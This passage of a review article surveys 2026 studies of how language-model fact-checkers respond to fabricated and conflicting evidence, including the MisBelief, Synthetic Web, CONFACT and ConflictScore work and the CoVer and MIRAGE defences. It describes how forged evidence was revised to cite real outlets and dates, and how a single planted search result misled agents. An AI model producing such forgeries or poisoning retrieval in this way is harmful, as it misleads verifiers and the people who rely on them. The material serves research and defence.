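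Both explanations are probably partly right, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. A direct test would use the same false sentences with two instructions, one asking whether the passage supports the claim and the other asking whether the claim is true regardless of what the passage says. Guan's group tried four wordings of their question, but on sentences written by language models, not on the false evidence.

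### Forgeries that improve with revision

MisBelief, the test behind the belief scores discussed earlier, is closer to what forgers might do, since few would settle for one bare sentence. Wan and colleagues published it in January 2026. It contains 4,800 false claims, three for each of 1,600 news articles on eight subjects. The easy claims are obvious falsehoods, the medium ones mix true and false details, and the hard ones stay close to the article but distort its meaning or omit important context.

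GPT-4.1 wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim. The first drafts were mock social media comments that hinted at the claim. In each round of revision, the model criticised a piece for lacking authenticity and then rewrote it in response.

One of the false claims is that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet connections across Latin America. In the first draft of the evidence, a commenter is surprised by the claim and expects to be offline that day. After one round, the evidence is a television news item in which unnamed experts warn of the disruption. After three rounds, the item is on Televisión Nacional de Chile, a real broadcaster, and local astronomers explain how the eclipse might affect satellites.

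The same thing happened across the whole set. The share of pieces naming one of five major news organisations, such as the BBC or Reuters, rose from 0.8% in the first drafts to 26.5% after three rounds. The share containing a date or time rose from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the average length more than doubled, to about 50 words.

The table shows the models' average belief in the hard claims, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the share of claims that scored 4 or 5, calculated from the accuracy figures published with the averages.

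| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds | Claims believed after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 80% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 83% |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 71% |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 | 45% |

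GPT-5's response depended on the quality of the fabrication. The first drafts made it more sceptical than it had been with no evidence, and it believed only 1% of the hard claims. Testing only those drafts could have led to the conclusion that GPT-5 resists fabricated evidence. After three rounds of revision, it believed about three-quarters of the same claims. Most of the change came in the first round, which took its average belief score to 3.57, and two further rounds after the third added only 0.06. A single piece of evidence from the third round was enough to raise GPT-5's belief by 85.4%.

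"Quality" here includes what the passages asserted as well as how convincing they sounded, because the revisions changed both. A commenter's surprise is hardly evidence of anything, whereas a television report featuring astronomers would be decent evidence if it existed. The sentences in the 2023 experiment were unpolished but stated the decisive point outright, and ChatGPT usually followed them. This suggests that an outright statement may matter more than style, though the comparison is loose because the two tests used different models and questions.

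The revisions also worked on false claims that people had really circulated. Wan and colleagues took 250 such claims from 16 existing datasets and had GPT-4.1 fabricate evidence for them in the same way. GPT-5 believed 4% of the claims without evidence, 6% with first drafts and 43% after three rounds of revision, still well below its figure for the hard claims. The researchers kept only claims that GPT-4.1 could recognise as false, which may have made these easier to reject.

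In a further experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 practical questions related to 800 of the claims, such as "Should I get vaccinated?", and compared its advice with and without the fabricated evidence. The advice changed in 29% of cases. The rate across all claims would presumably be lower, because the researchers had chosen claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5.

### Are larger models and reasoning models easier to fool?

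Wan and colleagues argue that larger models can be more susceptible to false evidence, perhaps because they are better at taking in what is in the prompt. The argument depends on one pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. With fabricated evidence, the larger model's belief scores were 4.8% higher on average.

Before either model had any evidence, the larger model's average on the hard claims was 35% above the smaller model's. After three rounds, it was only 4% above. The fabricated evidence raised the larger model's average by 1.29 points and the smaller model's by 1.79, so the smaller model was more susceptible if susceptibility is measured by the shift in the average. But the share of claims believed rose slightly more for the larger model, by 79 percentage points compared with 74. These results are mixed and come from only one pair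 of models, so they can't establish a trend with model size.

A comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo is more useful to anyone choosing a verifier, although the two differ in much more than size. GPT-5 finished with lower belief at all three levels of difficulty, but its advantage was small. After three rounds, it still rejected or doubted 26% of the hard claims, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several years older.

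The evidence about reasoning is better. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and Qwen-turbo can run with this feature on or off. The researchers tested both settings and counted them as separate models, which brings their total to seven. After three rounds, Qwen-turbo judged 71% of the hard claims to be true with reasoning on, compared with 45% with it off. Since the model is otherwise the same, the difference probably comes from the reasoning.

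Wan's group call this a "reasoning trap" and suggest that reasoning models put coherence with the passages ahead of their stored knowledge. But with the first drafts of the evidence, belief was slightly lower with reasoning on than off. Reasoning raised belief only when the evidence improved. It seems to have made the model respond more to the strength of the evidence, which is normally desirable in a verifier. If reasoning also raised belief in true claims with genuine support, "trap" would be the wrong word. MisBelief contains no such claims, so it cannot test this, and the result comes from only one model.

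### Is it a mistake to believe an uncheckable report?

GPT-4.1 revised the evidence specifically to remove conflicts with well-known facts. What remained was a set of reports that a model without a search tool couldn't check. A careful person in that position would also become more confident in the claim, and a standard rule of probability shows by how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

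The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the reader sees the report. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is how many times more likely such a report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the report is 20 times likelier to appear if the claim is true. The odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%, and the reader should now lean towards belief. If forgeries are so common that the report is only twice as likely to appear, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%, and the reader should still doubt the claim. (These numbers are invented.)

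How much a verifier should trust a passage depends on how common forgeries are, which the passage itself doesn't reveal. In MisBelief, every claim is false and every passage is forged, so a verifier that ignores all evidence would score well.

Human experts also found most of the fabricated evidence credible. Two misinformation specialists rated 200 pieces of it, using their own knowledge and no search engine. Their average credibility rating was 3.79 out of 5, and they found 89.5% of the pieces at least moderately credible. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' results, because the specialists rated the evidence while the models rated the claims. Still, it is hard to call a model's belief irrational when specialists found the same passages credible.

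This defence is much weaker for the easy claims, which a model should be able to reject from general knowledge. Without evidence, GPT-5 apparently did so. It gave them an average score of 1.19, compared with 1.94 for the hard claims under the same instructions, and accepted fewer than 0.5% of the easy claims. After three rounds of revision, it accepted 37% of them. In those cases, GPT-5 seems to have followed the fabricated reports over its general knowledge, which is a failure unless the standard is strict obedience to the passages.

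The subject of the claim also mattered. After three rounds, GPT-5 averaged 3.21 on hard claims about health and 4.08 on hard claims about sport. Wan and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more careful about health. Models may also be able to rule out some false claims about a drug from general medical knowledge, whereas they have learned little that would rule out an invented injury or transfer.

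The researchers counted a score of 3, the midpoint, as a correct rejection of a false claim, so a model that always answered 3 would have had perfect accuracy. A 3 is also a sensible answer for an unsupported report of a surprising event. GPT-5 scored about three-quarters of the hard claims above 3, so at best it treated an anonymous paragraph as ordinary journalism.

### A warning about intent

The warnings mentioned earlier, which Wan and colleagues call Deceptive Intent Shielding, are based on the idea that a forgery's purpose may be recognizable even when its content can't be checked. A second model reads the claim and each piece of evidence, explains how the evidence might influence readers, and writes a warning. The verifier reads this warning before it reads the evidence.

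The warnings reduced average belief in the false claims by between 8.4% and 40.9%, depending on the models involved. They worked best when GPT-4.1 wrote them. With those warnings, GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, and the share it believed fell from 74% to 36%. But GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries, and the researchers think a model may be especially good at spotting patterns like its own. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the warnings, GPT-5 still believed about 60% of the hard claims. A defender who doesn't know which model the forger used should probably expect something closer to the weaker result.

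The lack of a control with genuine evidence matters because the design could produce many false warnings. The second model was told to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, which genuine evidence for a true claim also does. GPT-5 sorted the forgeries by whether they supported the claim directly, indirectly or not at all, and found support in about 99% of them. This was meant to show that deceptive intent is detectable, but the test only measures whether a passage supports the claim, so an honest Reuters report would get the same label as a forged one.

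If a warning also lowered GPT-5's belief in a true claim by the same 1.1 points, from 4.0 to 2.9, the rating would fall slightly on the side of disbelief. The verifier would look more robust on MisBelief but be less useful for checking news.

Some warnings describe intent and also give a verdict on the claim. In one example, the forged evidence states that X-rays of a portrait revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie as a woman. The warning states that no credible scholarship supports this and that the evidence is probably fabricated. The second model must have reached this verdict from its own knowledge, so part of the benefit may come from giving the verifier a second opinion. That part would shrink for recent events outside both models' knowledge.

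### One planted article among thousands

In both experiments, the researchers put the false evidence directly into the prompt, whereas real forgers have to find a way to get it there. In their survey of misuse and defence, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide attacks on evidence by what they manipulate: the content of documents, the collection that a search draws on, or the search itself. They also find that research on language models as the vulnerable part of a fact-checking system is growing but still fairly limited.

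In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave the model a search tool and planted a single false article in the results. They had GPT-5 generate four artificial internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites in total. The websites include news outlets, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites, and 43% of them were designed to have low credibility. The people, laws and organisations are invented, so a model can't have learned about them in training. As a further check, the researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without searching.

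The remaining 587 questions require short answers rather than verdicts on claims, but the agent must still decide which sources to believe. It has up to 100 rounds to search and read. Each search returns ten results with a title, a snippet and the website's name, and the agent can open any article in full. In the second condition, the software inserts one false article at the top of the first search results and leaves everything else in place.

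The researchers' example question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on autonomous agents. At least four independent articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million per violation. The planted article gives $8.7 million instead, cites an unpublished review that doesn't exist, and calls the correct figure a common mistake based on an early draft of the law.

Each model answered every question ten times in each condition. The last column shows the drop in accuracy as a share of each model's accuracy before the article was planted.

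| Model | Accuracy without the planted article | Accuracy with it | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The drops for the first four models are far too large to be chance, even counting only the 587 different questions rather than the 5,870 runs per condition. Stronger models lost more percentage points because they started with higher scores, but GPT-5 and o3 lost a smaller share of their scores than the two weaker models. The smallest models failed almost completely in both conditions, so their results can't be used to measure deception. GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest model in both this experiment and MisBelief, so neither set of figures measures models released in 2026.

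This design avoids two of the problems with the earlier tests. It includes a condition without the planted article, a control that MisBelief lacks, which shows how well each model uses ordinary evidence about facts it doesn't know. The instructions also told the agents to be sceptical, warned them that articles might contain fabrications and asked them to compare several sources, so an agent that repeated the planted figure was failing at its task rather than obeying instructions.

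The agents' behaviour hardly changed when the false article was present. GPT-5 made 6.45 searches and article requests per question without it and 6.61 with it, although it could have made many more. Its stated confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell sharply. In the example about the penalty, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and gave the false figure with 90% confidence.

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents treat a high rank in the search results as a sign of reliability, but they tested the false article only at the top and never put an extra true article there for comparison. No single genuine document was supposed to contain the complete answer, so an agent often had to combine several, while the planted article was written for the question and could supply a ready-made answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from convenience rather than rank. The results also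 don't show how often wrong answers repeated the planted claim, although the model that graded the answers had instructions to record this.

To check that the questions were answerable, the researchers gave 50 of them, all from one of the four worlds, to people with the same search tool as the agents. The participants were right 98% of the time without the planted article and 93% with it. They didn't know which condition they were in, but they had been told that the world was invented, which the agents' instructions did not mention. It also seems that the same person could get a question in both conditions, so memory may have helped. The sample is small, and with 50 answers, a score of 93% would be compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 97%.

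Even the bottom of that range is far above GPT-5's 18.2%. The researchers use the human result only to show that the questions can be solved, and it is strong enough for that. The true articles could be found, and ordinary comparison of sources was usually enough to identify the false one.

Failure to search explains only some of the agents' mistakes. In some runs on the penalty question, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including ones with the correct figure, and still answered with the forged figure of $8.7 million.

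## What verifiers do with contradictory evidence

Some of GPT-5's runs on the penalty question showed that finding the truth is not enough, because a model still has to decide which article to follow. A verifier has the same problem whenever a search returns some passages that support a claim and others that contradict it.

Suppose the claim is that the Øresund Bridge opened in 1999, and the prompt contains the operator's timeline, which refutes it, and two blog posts that support it. The verifier could go by what it learned in training, the number of passages on each side, their order, their wording, or who published them. The publisher is a useful cue here because the operator is in a good position to know when its bridge opened. The number of passages is less useful if one blogger copied the other, because the copy adds no evidence. The order of the passages has no bearing on the date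 unless the software sorts them by reliability.

### Memory, stance and order

A model's own knowledge should help it check claims about a famous bridge. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models favoured passages that agreed with what they already knew. But this safeguard is weak. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT judged FEVER claims less accurately when given a false sentence beside the gold evidence than when given no evidence.

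*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Waterloo, investigates whether models weigh the evidence or repeat the position in the documents. Its first study tested six models using health questions and expert-annotated documents from the TREC Health Misinformation Tracks, a shared set of tests for search systems. It covered eight types of document and three ways of framing the question. The models' answers were nearly perfect when they were given helpful documents. When they were given false documents written from scratch for the test, agreement with the correct answer could fall almost to zero. Harmful documents that already existed reduced agreement less.

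A single helpful document among otherwise adversarial ones improved the answers substantially, so the models did not always follow the majority. Their own medical knowledge may well have led them to give the helpful document more weight. They also resisted misleading documents better on COVID-19 than on general health, which would fit this explanation if their training data covered the pandemic especially well.

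In the second study, five models checked scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours that journalists had investigated. They often reversed their verdicts when the document in the prompt took the opposite side. When the prompt contained two documents that disagreed, their verdicts were unstable and depended partly on which document came first.

The reversals alone don't show that the models failed to reason, because the evidence standard requires a verifier to reverse its verdict when the only document is changed to support the opposite one. But swapping the order of two passages doesn't change the evidence, so a verifier that answers "true" in one order and "false" in the other is wrong at least once, whichever standard applies.

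### Who published it

Schuster's group removed most other cues to isolate the effect of the publisher. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time to an equally plausible alternative, such as a different nationality or headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts that no model should have learned in training. They presented both versions as plain tables, so neither was better written, and showed every pair in both orders.

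The researchers attributed the tables to four types of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, named people, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. They then asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to choose between the two values. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The measure of source preference is

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

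where $A$ is one of the two values. Suppose a model gives "Norwegian" a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.80 when a government agency stands behind "Norwegian" and a social media user behind "Finnish". The preference for the government agency is then 0.25, or 25 points. (These numbers are invented.) The subtraction removes any leaning the model already had towards one of the values.

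All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled as having none. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, with named people and social media users close together at the bottom. Eleven ranked both government and newspapers above both types of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

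This ranking is a reasonable starting point for routine facts such as a headquarters or a date of birth, although Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking is right in every context. It is also easy to exploit, because a model that reads only the prompt can't check whether the BBC published a passage attributed to it. The forgeries in MisBelief named major news organisations more and more often as GPT-4.1 revised them.

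The sources a model says it trusts do not reliably predict its behaviour. The researchers asked models directly which source type they preferred in each of 15 pairs, without showing them any conflicting facts. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and pair, the stated preference had the same direction as the preference in the model's behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the two preferences had opposite directions.

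### One post, two copies

The next experiment set a government agency against social media users, who now outnumbered it. The researchers presented the users' version in three ways and measured how far the preference moved from where it had been when each side had one table.

| How the users' version appeared | Average change in preference (points) | Which version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
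| Two identical tables from two users | 33.90 | The users' |
| One table naming both users | 6.17 | The government's |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | The users' |

In both of the first two rows, two users back one value and one agency backs the other, but the models switched values only when the table appeared twice. In the last row, only one user backs the value in the repeated table, and the models still chose it. The models apparently responded to the amount of text on each side and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it.

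The rule for updating odds shows why this is a mistake. Say that a government record is 10 times likelier to give a particular value if that value is correct, and that a social media post is 3 times likelier. Two independent posts multiply to 9, which nearly balances the record, and a third would bring the total to 27 and outweigh it. A majority of weak sources can therefore beat a strong one quite properly. But a copy of the first post would exist whether or not the post was right, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and the total stays at 3. (The numbers are again invented.)

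A warning in the prompt helped, but usually not enough. When the researchers told the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition, the preferences moved back towards the government, though in most cases they didn't return to the original order. Training worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy of it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(t(U), s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(t(U), s(R)\big)$$

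$t$ is the original model and $s$ is the copy in training. $U$ is a prompt with one table on each side, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts. The second term, which has four times the weight, trains the copy to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original answers the same prompt without the repetition.

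Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when the sources were a government agency and a social media user. In a comparison between an agency and a table with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, but the model's preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5. The trained model may also give too little weight to genuine corroboration. After training, two separate tables from different users had much the same effect as one table naming both users, a format that had moved the original models very little.

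The experiment used short tables and a forced choice with no written reasoning, so its exact figures may not apply to a verifier that reads articles. But the situation it represents is common online, where many sites reprint the same text.

### CONFACT

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) present CONFACT, a dataset of real claims on which real publishers disagree. One example is the false claim that the French footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search for it returned a BBC article and a report by Iran's Mehr News Agency that contradicted each other.

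The researchers started with 3,180 claims that two earlier fact-checking datasets had labelled true or false. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers collected the top ten pages from Google. GPT-4 then judged each page's stance three times: from the web address alone, from the text, and from the text with written reasons. The majority judgement decided the stance. For 611 claims, at least one page supported the claim and at least one refuted it. That is 19.2% of the total, although the paper reports 17.8%.

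Human annotators then read a supporting and a refuting page for each of the 611 claims, checked the stances and rated the sources' credibility from 1 to 5. They confirmed a conflict for 287 claims, fewer than half. GPT-4 may have misjudged a page in many of the other cases, so the full set probably overstates how often the sources disagreed.

Rating the sources was also difficult. The annotators considered about 96% of the mainstream news sources neutral or better, but Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for bias and factual reliability, classed about 30% of them as unreliable, according to the paper. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the website's ratings have their own biases. The ratings also apply to a whole outlet, whatever the topic.

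Three small open models served as verifiers. Each received the five paragraphs that best matched the question and answered yes or no. The researchers tried adding information about the sources at three points:

- before ranking, by discarding pages from unreliable sources;
- during ranking, by adding a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score;
- in the prompt, by placing a description of the source beside each paragraph.

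The table gives the results for two of the models on the 611 claims, using the website's ratings. Each cell shows accuracy, then macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of separate scores for the "yes" claims and the "no" claims, so a verifier can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The top row is calculated from the number of claims of each kind.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
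| Always answer "no" | 79.5 / 44.3 | 79.5 / 44.3 |
| One verdict per paragraph, then a majority vote | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| Direct answer, no source information | 71.4 / 66.1 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| Discard unreliable sources | 71.5 / 66.3 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Rank by credibility and relevance | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Direct answer, sources described in the prompt | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
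| Written reasoning, no source information | 77.6 / 68.5 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| Written reasoning, sources described in the prompt | 78.1 / 68.3 | 76.9 / 73.9 |

Most of the claims are false, so a program that answered "no" to everything would be right 79.5% of the time. The majority vote has almost the same accuracy as that program and only a slightly higher macro-F1, so it almost never returned "yes". The best accuracy on this set, across all three models and every method, was 80.7%, only 1.2 percentage points better than ignoring the evidence and always answering "no". The macro-F1 scores are more encouraging because they show that the models could recognise some of the true claims.

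Information about the sources helped a little when it was in the prompt, but hardly at all when it was used earlier to filter or rank them. Discarding unreliable sources changed the scores by less than half a point, and ranking by credibility lowered them. The researchers point out that a reputable outlet may not have the most relevant paragraph. They also suspect that reducing a source's description to a score loses useful detail. Filtering may remove the page that shows where a false claim came from.

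When Llama-3.1 answered directly, describing the sources raised its F1 by at most about 3 points on the 611 claims and about 4 on the 287 that the annotators confirmed. When it wrote out its reasoning both with and without the description, it gained essentially nothing on the larger set. Asking the model to reason helped it more than telling it who had published the evidence. The paper describes a gain of 10 points, but its results don't show one in a like-for-like comparison.

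Wording also seems to have misled the models. One of the 50 Llama-3.1 mistakes the researchers analysed involved a question about whether climate change has increased the frequency of hurricanes. The sources used different datasets and disagreed, and the model agreed with the one that shared more keywords with the question. In other cases it followed several unreliable sources over one authoritative source. The paper doesn't give counts for each kind of mistake.

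These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest verifiers of 2026 would perform, although GPT-4o showed no clear advantage over them. The task is hard for people too. Four language-technology researchers each judged ten of the claims and were right only about half the time, whether or not they had information about the sources. They often answered "unsure", an option the models didn't have.

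### Reporting the disagreement

When sources conflict, "unsure" can be the right answer, though it is better to tell the reader what they disagree about. Models rarely chose even the simpler option in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers added the answer "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without named sources. Without named sources, nothing in the prompt favoured either value, so abstaining was the only justified answer. Qwen2.5-32B was the most cautious model in that condition, giving "Can't be answered" a probability of 59%.

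Longer answers need a different measure, because a verifier can mention one disagreement in one sentence and ignore a different one in the next. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split an answer into small factual statements. The model then compares each statement with each document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document counts as supporting if it supports any part of the statement.

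ConflictScore-Count is the share of statements that have at least one supporting and one contradicting document. ConflictScore-Ratio is the contradicting documents' share of all supporting and contradicting documents, averaged over the statements. Lower is better for both. The following table shows both scores for single statements about the bridge. The evidence is the operator's timeline, the engineers' page and a forged report of a 1999 opening.

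| Statement in the answer | Supporting | Contradicting | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 2000. | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The bridge opened in 1999. | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Two sources give 2000, and one gives 1999. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bridge opened in 2001. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The third statement gets the best possible score on both measures because every document supports part of it. The fourth is made up and every document contradicts it, but this doesn't worsen its score on the count, because no document supports it. The two scores therefore have to be read together.

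Neither score depends on whether the statement is true. The correct statement in the first row scores worse than the neutral one in the third, even though the only document contradicting it is forged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all documents as equally reliable. A verifier trained to lower these scores would learn to report every hoax as one side of a dispute.

Gemini-3.5-Flash correctly identified whether documents conflicted over a claim in 93% of 2,293 examples from existing datasets. Of the 50 errors examined, 28 came from wrong or outdated labels in the datasets.

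They then had three models write short reports from conflicting web pages on 100 contentious topics. Between 50% and 56% of the statements in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by only one or two percentage points, and a longer list of rules did no better overall. The share can't be read as a rate of overconfidence, because if the software splits a sentence such as "A gives 2000, whereas B gives 1999" in two, each half may count as contested. The researchers suspect that this penalised the most carefully attributed reports.

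Feedback from ConflictScore also improved the models' accuracy. Four models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions, using ten web documents. They then answered again after receiving the conflicts ConflictScore had found, and accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Simply telling the models to pay attention to the evidence produced part of this gain, and the feedback itself added 0.8 to 2.2 points.

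For Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the model that improved most, the software found conflicts in 221 answers. The feedback corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers and made 5 of the 171 right ones wrong. Each question had only two options, so a model that abandoned a wrong answer always arrived at the right one, which makes corrections easier than they would be in open-ended use. In one case where the feedback made a right answer wrong, one of the four models had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

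The method is slow because it compares every statement with every document. Checking the 2,293 examples with Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, took about six hours, or nearly ten seconds per example.

### When only the model knows there is a conflict

A reader who sees the sources can notice when they disagree. But if the sources all agree and only the model's memory contradicts them, the reader depends on the model to report the conflict. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models do this.

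A model can report such a conflict only if it can answer the question correctly on its own, so the researchers tested that first. They took 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a set of advanced exam questions. A language model classified 142 of them as having a wrong answer plausible enough to support a convincing document. The five models then answered those 142 questions repeatedly without any document, and the researchers kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

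Because of this filter, any model that follows the false document without comment has already given the correct answer, so ignorance can't explain the error. The filter also ensures that all five models face the same questions. However, the results apply only to what every model knows well. A model might not notice the conflict on a more obscure question, so the rate of warnings across all questions would presumably be lower.

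One of the questions describes a young man with a stab wound whose symptoms point to blood collecting around his heart. The right treatment is to drain it. The false document, written as an encyclopaedia article with references, recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. In one version of the task, the user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol with this text.

When the models had to choose an answer and justify it briefly, they chose the false document's answer more than half the time, except on an older test whose claims were easier to recognise as false. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. Every model kept the correct answer more often when it mentioned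 the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen in particular sometimes mentioned it and still followed the document.

The more plausible the document, the less often the models warned about it. In the practical tasks, the warning rate fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. This is the opposite of what users need, because obvious errors are easier to spot without help. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the mistake, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse, especially when asked for something like a hospital protocol.

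Warnings can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues also gave the models matching documents based on the correct answers, and the models occasionally reported a conflict in these, though much less often than with the false documents. The warnings are therefore still informative. The researchers add that some of the supposedly correct documents may contain errors.

### Scoring each passage before adding up the sides

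Two methods from 2026 try to resolve conflicts before the model answers. The first, described by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, has GPT-4o read each piece of evidence on its own and decide whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. In the same step, the model rates the evidence from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, how well the names, dates and places match, how reliable the source appears, and how much factual content it has. The quality score $q$ is the average of the four ratings. The software then adds up the scores on each side:

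$$A_{\text{support}} = \sum_{\text{supporting}} q_i \qquad A_{\text{refute}} = \sum_{\text{refuting}} q_i$$

The software keeps only the evidence on the side with the higher total, and drops any of it that is weak. GPT-4o then checks whether the remaining evidence establishes the claim. If the verdict is "supported", a further check rejects evidence that only quotes a rumour or is about something else.

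CoVer did much better on CONFACT than the earlier methods, all of which also ran on GPT-4o. It reached 89.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 83.1 on the 611 claims, compared with 80.8% and 74.2 for Ge and colleagues' method. On the 287 confirmed conflicts, it scored 88.4% and 77.1. These results are clearly better than always answering "no", unlike most results in the CONFACT paper.

The results on the researchers' own dataset, ContraNote, are less clear. It consists of posts on the social network X that had conflicting Community Notes, which are short comments users write to add context. CoVer had the highest accuracy, 86.0% against 82.8% for Ge and colleagues' older method, but the difference was not statistically significant. CoVer's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and refuted posts, was 64.5%, lower than the older method's 76.1%.

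About 81% of the posts in ContraNote are labelled "refuted". If the test had the same proportion, the two kinds of accuracy imply that CoVer recognised nearly 99% of the refuted posts but only about 30% of the supported ones. The corresponding figures for the older method are 87% and 65%. CoVer's design helps to explain this, because it treats both ties and insufficient evidence as "refuted" and applies its extra check only to "supported" verdicts. These rules are useful when most claims are false, but a newspaper that used CoVer to check its own mostly accurate articles could find many true claims marked "refuted".

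CoVer also adds quality scores without reducing the weight of copies, so repetition can make a false claim win. Suppose, using invented scores, that the operator's timeline gets 0.95 and a blog post with the wrong year gets 0.5. The timeline outweighs the one post, but if a second blogger copies the post, the supporting side totals 1.0 and the false claim wins unless the later checks reject the posts.

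Zhang and colleagues report that a request takes 5.8 seconds and costs $0.0059 on average. CoVer calls the model once for each piece of evidence and up to two more times for the checks, so a claim with ten pieces of evidence could take 12 calls. If the $0.0059 is for a single call, which seems likely given the small number of tokens, such a claim would cost about seven cents to verify.

### Falling back on memory

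The other method, from Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, can reject the evidence altogether. It was designed for long answers rather than verdicts, but a verifier could use the same procedure. The software splits the retrieved passages into sentences and pairs up sentences from different passages that share enough words. A small classifier then estimates whether the sentences in each pair support or contradict each other. The software also searches for evidence against the most prominent sentences. Each sentence gets a score:

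$$s = \log(1 + n) + \alpha \cdot \text{trust} + \beta \cdot \text{relevance}$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences that support it, "trust" is a rough rating of the website, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two terms. The software removes sentences one at a time as long as this makes the remaining set more consistent and better supported. If what remains still contains too many contradictions, or comes from too few websites, the model receives none of it and answers from memory. Otherwise, it receives only the sentences that survived.

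Researchers compared MIRAGE with ordinary retrieval by having GPT-4o-mini make small edits to genuine passages so that each contained at least one false statement or a misleading emphasis. With no evidence, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 75.9 out of 100 for factual quality. When half the passages were edited, it scored 53.9 with ordinary retrieval and 83.4 with MIRAGE. When all of them were edited, the scores were 39.9 and 78.0. With clean passages, MIRAGE performed about as well as ordinary retrieval.

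The result for half-edited evidence is more impressive. MIRAGE scored 7.5 points higher than the model did from memory, so it must have kept useful information from the good passages. When every passage was bad, it scored only 2 points higher than memory alone, and most of the recovery came from ignoring the search results, as Eletter and colleagues say.

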